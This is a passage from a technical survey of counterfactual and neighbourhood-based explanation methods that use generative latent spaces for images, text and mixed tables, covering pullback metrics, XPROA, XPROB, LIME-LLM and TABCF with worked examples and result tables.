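They call the injected images reliable counterfactuals, but whether these are also better explanations depends on the question. They are better for learning what distinguishes a round galaxy from a cigar-shaped one, while the plain images are better for learning how the weak classifier behaves, since an image that it accepts and a better model rejects reveals a fault. The same disagreement between being true to the data and being true to the model arises with Shapley values.

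A third experiment used faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels generated by StyleGAN3. As the black box, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of human judges to decide whether a face was smiling. Five blending steps changed the label in 71% of cases and 20 steps in 99%. Training the flow took about 22 hours, compared with 80 seconds for the digits. Cao and colleagues name this training time as the main limitation for generators with very large latent spaces, such as diffusion models.

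Researchers still disagree about whether counterfactuals for images need a latent space. *CLEAR* (2026) argues for one because guiding a diffusion model through pixel space takes many computationally intensive steps. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) apply flow matching directly to pixels in *CounterFlow*. They report state-of-the-art realism and success in reaching the target class, with much less computation than earlier methods based on adversarial networks or diffusion.

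## Whether neighbours in the latent space are neighbours in the data: the case of text

ABELE and POEM choose neighbours by the distance between codes. This assumes that codes close to z decode to inputs close to x. But a decoder can stretch some parts of the latent space far more than others, so the same small step may barely change one input and greatly change another. The risk is greater with text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

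### Measuring distance through the decoder

Suppose a decoder turns a single number into a point on a parabola, D(z) = (z, z²). At z = 0, a step of 0.1 moves the output from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.01), a distance of about 0.1. At z = 5, the same step moves it from (5, 25) to (5.1, 26.01), a distance of about 1.0. The codes within 0.1 of z would therefore decode to a neighbourhood about ten times as wide around the second point as around the first.

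The pullback metric corrects for this by measuring each latent step by the change it causes in the output. Let J(z) be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each output number changes with each number in the code. A small step δ moves the output by about J(z)δ, so

‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ G(z) δ, where G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

For the parabola, J(z) has the entries 1 and 2z, so G(z) = 1 + 4z². This is 1 at z = 0 and 101 at z = 5, and the square root of 101 is about 10, which matches the stretch above. For longer moves, we add up the lengths of the small steps along a path, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path. The codes 0 and 5 differ by 5, but the path between them is about 25.9 long. When the code has two or more numbers, the shortest path is usually curved, because going around a stretched region can be shorter than going through it.

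Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, point out that plain latent distances have no units and depend on details of the network. For example, if we halved every code and adjusted the decoder to compensate, every latent distance would halve, but the decoder's outputs and the pullback distances would stay the same.

Their generator was a variational autoencoder whose decoder returns a mean μ(z) and a spread σ(z) for each output number. The expected metric then has two terms:

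G(z) = J_μ(z)ᵀ J_μ(z) + J_σ(z)ᵀ J_σ(z)

The σ term is meant to make paths longer where the decoder is uncertain, so that the shortest paths stay close to the codes of real data. But an ordinary network gives arbitrary values of σ where it had no training data. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore used a network whose σ grows with distance from the training codes.

They tested the metric by clustering the codes of handwritten digits, three digits at a time. Replacing straight-line distance with the pullback distance raised the F-measure, which is 100% for a perfect grouping, from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. So the codes of two different digits can be closer in straight-line distance than the codes of two images of the same digit.

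The distortion is not always this serious. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders trained on faces and house numbers, where straight lines between codes were close to the shortest paths. That evidence covers one type of network and two datasets, so the amount of distortion has to be checked for each generator.

#### Following curved paths to a counterfactual

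*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) uses the metric to search for counterfactuals. Ordinary gradient descent moves the code in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The paper's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of G(z) before each step, which favours directions in which the decoded record changes slowly. A second version also includes b's internal representation in the metric. Both versions need b's gradients, so neither works when b is a black box.

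On census records, 100 steps of ordinary descent changed the label in 99% of cases, and the curved search did so in 96%. The average distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training record was 0.33 with ordinary descent and 0.06 with the curved search. On a credit dataset, the curved search reduced this distance only from 0.026 to 0.021, and the success rate fell from 100% to 92%. The curved search stays closer to the data partly because it moves less far in the same number of steps, but when Pegios and colleagues compared census counterfactuals at equal levels of confidence, those from the curved search were still closer. They note that the method needs reliable estimates of the decoder's uncertainty, and that existing ways to get them only work in low-dimensional latent spaces.

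The pullback metric also inherits any fault in the distance used for the outputs, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out. If that distance compares pixels, the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning returns.

Text poses a further obstacle because a text decoder ends by picking words, an operation that is not differentiable. A small step in the latent space either leaves the sentence unchanged or changes at least one word. Researchers who explain text classifiers have instead looked for autoencoders whose training gives similar texts nearby codes.

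### Two conditions on the generator

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, set two conditions that a generator should meet:

- **Reconstruction:** decoding the code of x should return x, or something very close to it. Otherwise the neighbourhood surrounds a different text.
- **Locality preservation:** similar texts should have nearby codes, so that neighbours found in the latent space are also close to x as texts.

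The locality condition, as worded, requires only that similar texts have nearby codes. An explanation also needs nearby codes to decode to similar texts. An encoder that gave every text nearly the same code would meet the condition, but a code near z could then decode to any text.

Given these conditions, Cai and colleagues chose the denoising adversarial autoencoder, whose training tends to give similar texts nearby codes. They avoided the variational autoencoder because its Kullback–Leibler penalty limits how much information the code holds about each text, which weakens reconstruction.

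### XSPELLS: random codes and a latent tree

An earlier method, XSPELLS, did use a variational autoencoder. Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, adapted the latent version of LORE to short texts:

1. Encode the text x as a code z of 500 numbers.
2. Draw 600 random codes and keep the 200 closest to z.
3. Decode these codes into sentences and have b label them.
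4. If one label makes up less than 40% of the neighbours, add artificial codes for that label.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the numbers in the code.
6. Show the five closest sentences that follow the same path through the tree as x and get the same label. Also show the five closest that break the rule for that path and get a different label.
7. List the most frequent words in each group.

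They tested it on tweets containing hate speech and tweets about films, with a random forest and a neural network as black boxes. The latent tree agreed with b on 97% to 98% of the neighbours, compared with 62% to 92% for LIME's surrogate. But this does not show that the neighbours resemble x.

The reconstructions suggest that many neighbours in the latent space were not neighbours in the data. Lampridis and colleagues compared each tweet with its reconstruction by the cosine distance between their tf-idf vectors, which are word counts that give more weight to rare words. The distance is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they have no words in common. The average distance was 0.26 for the hate speech data and 0.59 for the film tweets, where the autoencoder had only 1,998 training texts. One film tweet called a debut "eccentric enough to stave off doldrums"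 but forgettable. Its exemplars included "this extremely unfunny movie in at 80min", which is also negative but otherwise has little in common with the tweet.

Random sampling makes this worse, because distances between codes of 500 numbers concentrate around their average. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, the closest 200 of 600, which XSPELLS keeps, would lie between roughly 29 and 31.2 from a typical z, while the average distance is about 31.6. The codes it keeps are then hardly closer than the ones it discards, and the neighbourhood is nearly a random sample of everything the decoder can generate.

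Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the autoencoder and still needs to be evaluated with people. In a longer version of the paper, Guidotti, Lampridis and colleagues added a greedy algorithm that makes the counter-exemplars more varied, but kept the randomly generated neighbours.

### XPROA: interpolating from real counterfactuals

XPROA replaces random sampling with a search that starts from real texts. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, introduced the method, and the 2023 paper refined it. In the later version, it works as follows:

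1. Encode x as z. From a stored collection of 20,000 real texts, take the 20 with the closest codes that b labels differently from x. These are the landmarks.
2. Pick two landmarks at random and interpolate between their codes.
3. Decode the interpolated codes and have b label them. From each one that still gets a different label from x, interpolate again, this time towards z.
4. Decode the codes from this second interpolation and add the texts to a pool of candidates. The closest counterfactual among them becomes a landmark for the next round.
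5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 20 new landmarks, then start another round with these. Stop when successive rounds find no closer counterfactual, or at a fixed limit.
6. Remove duplicates and keep the closest candidates with each label, up to 400 in total.
7. Fit a linear regression that predicts b's output from the words each text contains, giving closer texts more weight.

The interpolation between two codes z_p and z_q produces the points

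zᵢ = z_p + i · (z_q − z_p) / (s + 1), for i = 0, 1, …, s

With s = 10, as in the experiments, this gives z_p and ten evenly spaced points on the way to z_q. The paper's formula has z_p − z_q instead, which would lead away from z_q.

Interpolating between landmarks produces a variety of texts on the far side of the decision boundary. Interpolating from these texts towards z produces texts on both sides of the boundary, from which the surrogate can learn where b's label changes. Increasing s from 6 to 14 made little difference, because the extra codes mostly decoded to sentences that were already in the pool.

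Unlike XSPELLS and ABELE, XPROA fits its surrogate to words rather than latent codes, so the coefficients are readable. The surrogate ignores word order, but it gives weights to words that x does not contain, which LIME cannot do.

#### An unexpected use of "sausage"

One explanation shows why these extra words can be useful. A neural network labelled the review "the desserts were very bland" as negative. XPROA found the expected counterfactual, "the desserts were very good", but it also gave high weights to "sausage" and "rooms". The network still labelled one generated neighbour, "the sausage were very good", as negative.

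Cai and colleagues looked for the cause in the classifier's training data. Both words appeared fewer than 20 times in 20,000 reviews. "Sausage" was more than four times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "rooms" about twice as frequent. The classifier had apparently learned to treat them as signs of a bad review. Deleting words from the original sentence could not have revealed this.

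### Tests on Yelp and Amazon reviews

Cai and colleagues evaluated XPROA on Yelp restaurant reviews and the titles of Amazon product reviews. Both are very short, averaging 8.8 and 8.5 words. The black boxes were a random forest and a neural network with an LSTM layer, which processes words in sequence. They were 91% and 95% accurate on Yelp but only 77% and 78% on Amazon. The generator trained on 200,000 texts from each source.

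The main test removes from x the words that the explanation weights in favour of b's label and adds or repeats words weighted against it, provided their weights exceed 0.1. The confidence drop is how far b's confidence in its original label then falls, so a larger drop is better.

The table also includes XPROB, a version without a latent space, described later in this section. "ABELE" here means XPROA with ABELE's genetic search in place of interpolation and everything else unchanged. All three latent methods used the same denoising autoencoder.

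| | LIME | XSPELLS | ABELE | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop, Amazon, forest | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.235 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Confidence drop, Amazon, network | 0.343 | 0.106 | 0.281 | 0.567 | 0.610 |
| Confidence drop, Yelp, forest | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.458 | 0.751 | 0.690 |
| Confidence drop, Yelp, network | 0.506 | 0.288 | 0.448 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| Fidelity, lowest to highest | 0.896–0.963 | 1.000 | 0.935–0.943 | 0.938–0.959 | 0.903–0.938 |
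| Seconds per explanation | 0.02–0.11 | 13–15 | 62–157 | 4–17 | 0.8–1.0 |

#### Perfect fidelity, poor explanations

XSPELLS has perfect fidelity in every test, but its confidence drops are the smallest, about 0.11 on Amazon. Its fidelity is perfect because its surrogate is a decision tree, which can keep splitting until it separates all its training samples. The other methods use linear surrogates, which cannot do this.

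XSPELLS doesn't show the user the tree's rules, however accurate they are, because they are about numbers in the latent code. It instead reports which words are frequent in a handful of generated sentences. For the review about bland desserts, the most frequent words in the exemplars were "within", "num" and "days". Editing the review based on such words hardly changes b's output. A surrogate can therefore match b perfectly on the neighbourhood and still lead to an explanation that gives the user no useful information about x.

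#### How far the test supports XPROA

XPROA's confidence drops are much larger than LIME's, but the test favours methods that can add words. Adding "hate" or "terrible" to a positive review would lower most classifiers' confidence, whatever the reason for the original label. With LIME, the only possible changes are removing or repeating words already in the review.

The ability to add words is only part of the explanation, since XSPELLS and ABELE can also add words and did much worse. The comparison with ABELE is more informative because only the search differs. Its genetic search tended to produce the same sentence repeatedly. For "i love this story", all five of its exemplars read "the best cd s classic classics! the beautiful". Distinct codes are of little use if they decode to the same text, so a method has to check that the sentences vary as well as the codes.

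XPROA did worst on stability. Cai and colleagues put 200 pairs of an adjective and a noun into five templates, such as "The soup is terrible" and "This is a very terrible soup", and explained the Yelp network's label for each sentence. The network's outputs hardly differed within a set of five. The average cosine similarity between the weights a method gave the two words across each set was 0.776 for XPROA, 0.819 for LIME and 0.863 for ABELE. Cai and colleagues attribute XPROA's lower score to the variety of its neighbourhoods, which helps it find the boundary but brings in different extra words each time.

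### Swapping the generator

Cai and colleagues changed only the autoencoder and kept the black box, the Amazon network, fixed to find out how much the explanations depend on the generator. They trained denoising adversarial and variational autoencoders with the same network structure and four code lengths. The reconstruction loss is the cross-entropy between a text and its reconstruction, so lower is better.

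| Numbers in the code | Denoising: reconstruction loss | Denoising: confidence drop | Variational: reconstruction loss | Variational: confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.77 | 0.464 | 25.23 | 0.329 |
| 64 | 5.47 | 0.528 | 25.72 | 0.268 |
| 96 | 4.18 | 0.557 | 27.00 | 0.296 |
| 128 | 3.93 | 0.567 | 27.75 | 0.332 |

Longer codes improved both the reconstructions and the explanations with the denoising autoencoder, but not with the variational one, where reconstruction became slightly worse and the confidence drop stayed between 0.268 and 0.332 without a clear trend. LIME, which deletes words, scored 0.343 on the same black box, so XPROA with the variational autoencoder was no better than LIME and far slower.

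The losses are easier to interpret per word. If they are sums over a text of about 8.5 words, the best denoising autoencoder typically gives the correct word a probability of about 63%, while the variational autoencoder with the same code length gives it about 4% and so barely reconstructs the text.

Cai and colleagues explain the gap between the two types mainly by the layout of their latent spaces. The experiment can't establish this, because the variational autoencoders' poor reconstruction alone might account for the gap. Even the weakest denoising autoencoder has less than half the loss of any variational one. Separating the two explanations would require generators that reconstruct equally well but arrange their codes differently.

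#### A neighbourhood around the wrong text

The review title "stay the hell away from this book", which the black box labelled negative with a confidence of 0.86, shows how the method fails. With the denoising autoencoder, XPROA's neighbours included "stay the hell away for this book", with the same label, and "enjoy the movie away from this book", with the opposite one. The sentences have poor grammar but are recognisable variants of the title.

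With the variational autoencoder, the neighbours with the same label included "where s roy with the rest?" and "where is jamie lee s a?", and the counterfactuals included "where s roy with my mind". None contains "stay", "hell", "away" or "book". A linear surrogate cannot estimate the effect of a word that appears in none of its training texts, so such neighbours provide no evidence about the words that matter most in the title. The surrogate may still fit b well on sentences about Roy.

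The user might notice this failure because XPROA shows the sentences. It would be harder to notice from the word weights alone.

### XPROB: editing real texts by counting words

Cai and colleagues avoided using a generator because of this dependence. Their method, XPROB, also starts from real texts that b labels differently from x, but it chooses them by tf-idf distance and edits their words directly. It inserts words from x one at a time, so each text becomes more like x and crosses b's decision boundary along the way.

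XPROB can put a word w between two existing words or use it to replace a stretch of text. It picks the edit with the highest score:

score = P(w follows the word before it) · P(w precedes the word after it) / eʳ

Here r is the number of words that the edit replaces. The probabilities are computed from counts in 20,000 real texts. For example, the first is the number of texts in which w comes directly after the preceding word, divided by the number of texts that contain the preceding word. A combination that never occurs gets a probability of 1/20,001 instead of zero.

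Suppose XPROB is putting "bland" into "the desserts were good". Assume that "bland" follows "were" in 2% of the texts that contain "were", that 0.1% of all texts end in "bland", and that "bland good" never occurs. Replacing "good" then scores 0.02 · 0.001 / e, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶, while inserting "bland" before "good" scores 0.02 / 20,001, or about 1 × 10⁻⁶. XPROB therefore replaces "good", which gives "the desserts were bland", and anyone can check such a decision by looking at the counts.

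Dividing by eʳ discourages large replacements. Without this division, the method would tend to replace the entire text with the single word w, because the beginning and end markers occur in every text and so have an outsized influence on the score.

#### Similar scores with worse grammar

XPROB's confidence drops were close to XPROA's in all four tests (see the table of results). XPROB took about a second per explanation and was the most stable method in the template test, with a similarity of 0.888. The weights it gave to neutral nouns varied by 0.019 on average, about a third of the variation with XPROA.

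In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with BERT, a pretrained language network, as the black box. On Amazon, the confidence drop was 0.584 for XPROB and 0.583 for the latent method. On Yelp, it was 0.760 for XPROB and 0.770 for the latent method. Each explanation took 1.0 second with XPROB, about 9 seconds with the latent method, and about six minutes with ABELE's genetic search.

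These results weaken the case for realistic neighbours as well as the case for latent spaces. Many of XPROB's sentences are unrealistic, such as "desserts were the very bland" and "this story i love". If realism were the main reason for XPROA's success, XPROB should have done clearly worse. Both methods start from nearby counterfactuals and move towards x, which concentrates the neighbours around the relevant part of the boundary. This may matter more than whether each sentence is good English, at least for classifiers of short reviews.

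XPROB still depends on its collection of texts, although less strongly. In the 2024 tests on the Amazon LSTM network, the confidence drop was 0.478 with 2,000 texts, 0.543 with 5,000 and 0.593 with 80,000. Even with 2,000 texts, XPROB did slightly better than XPROA with its shortest denoising code, which needed an autoencoder trained on 200,000 texts.

With 5,000 texts, XPROB also handled the title that the variational autoencoder had failed on. Its counterfactuals included "hell is a great book" and, more surprisingly, "stay away from this book", which b labels positive. The second points to a real weakness in the classifier, which can miss a plain warning once "the hell" is removed. LIME could also have generated this sentence by deleting those two words, so finding the weakness didn't require a latent space or new vocabulary.

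### LIME-LLM: filling masked words with a language model

A large language model can write more fluent neighbours than XPROB without any training on the user's texts. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's on-off switches but has a language model replace the masked words. For each neighbour, the method chooses which words to mask, and the language model must leave the rest unchanged. Each mask produces one text, and the surrogate is a linear model with the masks as its inputs.

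This restriction responds to LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole text. A paraphrase may change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected b. Fixed masks at least give the surrogate a record of which words changed.

LIME-LLM generates only 20 neighbours, in two equal groups:

- **Neutral infill:** the language model fills the gaps so that the text should keep b's label.
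- **Boundary infill:** it fills them so that the label should change. The masks favour words that probably matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them. This prevents the model from replacing "terrible" with "poor" when "great" is needed.

The black box then labels the results. Each neighbour's weight is the average of two similarities to x, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings.

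The masks do not record everything that affects b. If "terrible" is masked, neutral infill may produce "awful" and boundary infill "great". Both neighbours have the same mask, but b will probably label them differently. The coefficient for "terrible" is therefore an average over the replacements the language model generated, and would change with a different mix of the two strategies.

#### Agreement with human annotators

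Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers on three datasets, using 50 texts from each. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains grammatically acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They kept only texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and from CoLA only unacceptable sentences.

People had marked the words that justified each label. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that an explanation ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random rankings score 0.5 on average. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

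| | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, even though integrated gradients uses the classifier's internals. Its lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 was only 0.016, which means little with 50 texts. On a related measure that is more sensitive to unmarked words ranked near the top, integrated gradients scored higher on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly higher on HateXplain.

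Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal on CoLA, but an explanation without signal should score about 0.5, and LIME scores 0.255. A score that low means that LIME consistently ranks the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. The low scores might come from the direction of the weights or from the way deletion affects these classifiers. Either way, the reported 135% improvement over LIME on CoLA is not a good measure of what fluent neighbours contribute.

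A more basic problem is that the test measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, and not faithfulness. It rewards explanations that pick the words a person would pick. A language model can predict these words well, and LIME-LLM uses such predictions to choose what to mask and how to fill the gaps. Mihaila and colleagues also adjusted the prompts using development examples with words marked, in some cases by a language model. Agreement with people could therefore come partly from the language model rather than from b. A test on classifiers known to rely on the wrong words would show whether LIME-LLM can report reasons that people would not expect.

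The method is slower than LIME but practical for occasional use. It took 150 calls and about 58 minutes to explain the 150 texts, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours, and it failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because of safety filters on the language model.

Mihaila and colleagues state that averaging the two similarities consistently improves the results, but in their tests word overlap alone did better on CoLA (0.622) and embeddings alone on SST-2 (0.697). Changing the language model had a larger effect. With GPT-4.1, the SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578, which removed about two-thirds of the lead over SHAP. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose to 0.659 on HateXplain but fell to 0.544 on CoLA, the same as SHAP's.

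## Latent spaces for tables that mix numbers and categories

A decoder for tables has to choose one category for each categorical column, just as a text decoder has to choose words, because a record can't list an applicant's occupation as 60% clerk and 40% driver. But the latent space represents the whole record with one set of continuous numbers, so a single small step can change income and occupation together. Training the autoencoder determines how large a difference in income counts as much as a change of job, usually without anyone noticing.

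### Encoding and decoding a mixed record

Numerical columns need a common scale before encoding, either from 0 to 1 or with a standard deviation of 1. The network can learn an embedding, a short vector of numbers, for each category. Unlike Gower's distance or one-hot coding, embeddings can place "clerk" nearer to "cashier" than to "surgeon" if the data support it.

The decoder returns a value x̂ for each numerical column and a probability p for each category. A typical reconstruction loss adds two kinds of error:

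loss = w · Σ (x − x̂)² + Σ (−ln p(correct category))

The first sum covers the numerical columns and the second, the cross-entropy, covers the categorical ones. The weight w is often simply 1.

This loss determines how much errors in numeric columns count relative to errors in categorical ones. Suppose incomes range from 500 to 4,500 with a standard deviation of 500, as in the earlier example, and the data also include a region column with ten equally common values. A decoder with no information about a record does best by returning the average income and a probability of 0.1 for every region. The table shows the resulting average loss when w is 1.

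| | Income scaled 0–1 | Income standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from not knowing income | 0.016 | 1 |
| Loss from not knowing region | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Region's loss divided by income's | 147 | 2.3 |

If the code is too short to hold both columns, storing region reduces the training loss far more than storing income, especially when income ranges from 0 to 1. Two applicants who differ only in income then get nearly the same code, and the neighbours of x in the latent space can have very different incomes.

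A variational autoencoder can drop a column even when the code is long enough to store it, because storing it increases the penalty on the codes. In the simplest case, a linear autoencoder that gives the squared error and the penalty equal weight stores a normally distributed column, independent of the others, only if the column's variance exceeds 0.5. It would therefore store the standardised income, with a variance of 1, but drop the same income scaled from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.016.

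One remedy is to let the decoder learn a spread σ for each numerical column and replace the squared error with (x − x̂)²/2σ² + ln σ. Changing a column's units then only adds a constant to the loss. But the balance now depends on how predictable each column is, and b still doesn't affect it.

The simplest way to decode a valid category is to pick the most probable one. This is enough for a method that only decodes latent codes and uses b to label the results. It is a problem for gradient-based searches because the chosen category stays the same until another becomes more probable, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

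### A framework for any type of data

*Exploiting auto-encoders for explaining black-box classifiers* (Guidotti, 2022) extends the approach of ABELE and XSPELLS to any type of data. Like those methods, the framework fits a decision tree to latent codes. It is meant to address two weaknesses of earlier local methods, which turn data into binary vectors and fit the surrogate to unrealistic inputs.

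For a table, the decoded neighbours are ordinary records, so a user can compare an applicant whom b rejects with a similar one whom b accepts, but the tree's rules still refer to numbers in the latent code. *Explanations Go Linear*, by Piaggesi et al., instead uses ILLUME, whose encoding is linear around each record.

### REVISE and C-CHVAE

Other methods for mixed records search for a single counterfactual. REVISE (2019) trains a variational autoencoder with fully connected layers and searches its latent space by gradient descent. The search balances b's error on the target label against the distance between the decoded record and x. Because it needs b's gradients, it doesn't work with a random forest or with a model that returns only labels.

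C-CHVAE (2020) uses random sampling instead:

1. Encode x as z.
2. Draw random codes from a small sphere around z, decode them and have b label the records.
3. If no record gets the target label, enlarge the sphere and repeat.
4. Return a record that gets the target label and is close to x.

It needs only b's labels. It can also hold chosen columns fixed because its conditional autoencoder receives those columns as separate inputs.

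### TABCF: an autoencoder designed for tables

Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, kept the gradient search of REVISE but changed the autoencoder. Theirs processes a record in four steps:

1. **Make tokens.** Each column becomes a token, a vector of fixed length. For a numerical column, the network multiplies the value by a learned vector and adds another. For a categorical column, it looks up the learned vector of the category.
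2. **Encode.** A transformer, a network that updates each token using all the others, turns the tokens into the mean and spread of a code. This lets it capture dependencies between columns, such as income and rent.
3. **Decode.** A second transformer turns the code back into tokens.
4. **Restore the columns.** A sigmoid function keeps each numerical value between 0 and 1, and a Gumbel-Softmax function picks one value for each categorical column.

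Panagiotou and colleagues prefer accurate reconstruction to a perfectly normal distribution of codes. They keep the penalty on the codes weak, lowering its weight from 0.001 to 0.00001 during training. This makes the code less likely to leave out a column with a small variance.

#### Gumbel-Softmax with three categories

Gumbel-Softmax makes a random choice between categories in a way that allows gradients to pass through. Given probabilities pᵢ, it computes

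yᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Each gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a definite choice. Suppose the decoder gives three occupations the probabilities in the first row.

| | Clerk | Driver | Cashier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
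| ln p | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random noise g | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| ln p + g | −0.59 | −0.30 | −1.91 |
| y at τ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| y at τ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| y at τ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

"Driver" has the highest sum, so it is chosen in this draw. Over many draws, each category comes up with its own probability, so "driver" would come up 30% of the time.

TABCF, which uses τ = 1, gives b the definite choice (0, 1, 0) but computes the gradient from the soft values (0.38, 0.51, 0.10). The black box therefore receives only valid categories, while the gradient still indicates whether a shift towards "clerk" would help. However, the gradient is approximate, and the same code can decode to different occupations on different draws unless one probability is close to 1.

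#### The three-term loss

The search starts at z, the code of x, and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps to find a code h that minimises

loss(h) = max(0, 1 − logit b(D(h))) + λ₁ · ‖x − D(h)‖₁ + λ₂ · ‖z − h‖₂

The logit is the logarithm of the odds that b assigns to the target label. The first term reaches zero at a logit of 1, which is a probability of 0.73, so it pushes the record somewhat past the decision boundary. The second term sums the absolute differences between the columns of x and those of the decoded record, which encourages the search to leave columns unchanged. The third term is the straight-line distance between the codes.

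Panagiotou and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the weights λ₁ and λ₂, each between 0 and 1, on census data and set both to 1. Larger weights kept the counterfactuals closer to x but made it harder to change the label.

The second and third terms of this loss both weigh changes in category against changes in numerical values. The weighting is visible in the second term, where one-hot coding makes a change of job count as much as moving two numerical columns across their entire ranges. In the third term, it depends on how the autoencoder has arranged the codes, so the user can't read it off.

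#### Results on five datasets

The test used four financial datasets and the Adult census data, where b predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tables had 4 to 14 numerical columns and 3 to 9 categorical ones. For each table, Panagiotou and colleagues tried to find counterfactuals for 1,000 records with the unwanted label.

They also tested two methods that search the columns directly by gradient descent. Wachter and co-authors' 2017 method leaves categories unchanged, while DiCE can change them. The table gives averages over the five datasets, and every column after the first covers only successful counterfactuals. The last column is the sum of the absolute changes in the data's numerical columns, in standard deviations.

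| | Share that get the target label | Categorical columns changed | Numerical columns changed | Size of numerical changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 92% | none | 100% | 4.18 |
| DiCE | 93% | 18% | 85% | 2.12 |
| REVISE | 54% | 25% | 98% | 2.44 |
| C-CHVAE | 97% | 29% | 100% | 0.43 |
| TABCF | 99% | 27% | 83% | 1.17 |

TABCF clearly improves on REVISE, the method it most resembles, but its lead over C-CHVAE is much less clear. Their success rates differ by only two percentage points, and C-CHVAE did better on the Adult dataset, with 99% against 95%. C-CHVAE also made smaller numerical changes on all five datasets, although most of the difference in the averages comes from a bank marketing dataset, where the changes totalled 0.46 for C-CHVAE and 3.69 for TABCF.

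#### Why rounding favours numerical columns

Panagiotou and colleagues argue that the other methods have a feature-type bias, meaning they tend to change numerical columns regardless of which columns matter to b. On the Adult dataset, DiCE changed numerical columns 94% of the time, even though education and occupation also influenced b's output, according to Shapley values.

They suspect the cause is rounding after every step. If DiCE represents an occupation as (1, 0, 0) and a gradient step changes this to (0.9, 0.2, 0), rounding restores (1, 0, 0), so repeating such steps never changes the occupation. An income that rises by 0.02 per step, by contrast, has risen by 0.2 after ten. DiCE also penalises one-hot columns that don't add up to 1, which discourages the intermediate values a gradual change would need.

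Panagiotou and colleagues call this explanation an assumption and illustrate it with one run of DiCE. It fits DiCE well but not C-CHVAE, which samples codes at random and so makes no gradual progress that rounding could undo. C-CHVAE also changed slightly more of the categorical columns than TABCF did. It differs mainly in changing every numerical column, which imperfect reconstruction could explain. For example, an income of 800 that decodes to 803 counts as a change, while an occupation often decodes exactly. Running TABCF with rounding in place of Gumbel-Softmax would have isolated the effect of rounding, but Panagiotou and colleagues varied only its loss weights.

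It is also unclear what would count as unbiased. On Adult, TABCF changed 54% of the four numerical columns and 33% of the eight categorical ones, or about 2.2 and 2.6 columns per record. The counts are similar, but a numerical column was more likely to change than a categorical one. Neither equal counts nor equal rates are desirable in themselves, because the columns that change should depend on b.

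TABCF does not constrain the changes it proposes, so it can recommend that an applicant become younger, or gain a degree without getting older. Panagiotou and colleagues leave immutable columns and causal relationships to future work, and suggest handling them by conditioning the latent space, as C-CHVAE does for immutable columns.

### Three generators from 2025

#### LAPACE: paths to typical records

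Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, arrange the latent space in clusters. Their autoencoder uses several normal distributions for the codes instead of one, with five for each label in the tests on tables. It trains on the labels that b predicts rather than the true ones, so b influences how the codes are arranged. The loss uses squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories, with a weight on each term.

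The centre of each cluster decodes to a typical record of its class. To explain x, the LAPACE method draws a straight line from z to each centre of the target class and decodes points along it. It then uses b to label the decoded records, which requires no gradients of b. On each line, the first record with the target label is the closest counterfactual. Later records are more typical of the class and more likely to keep their label if the bank retrains its model.

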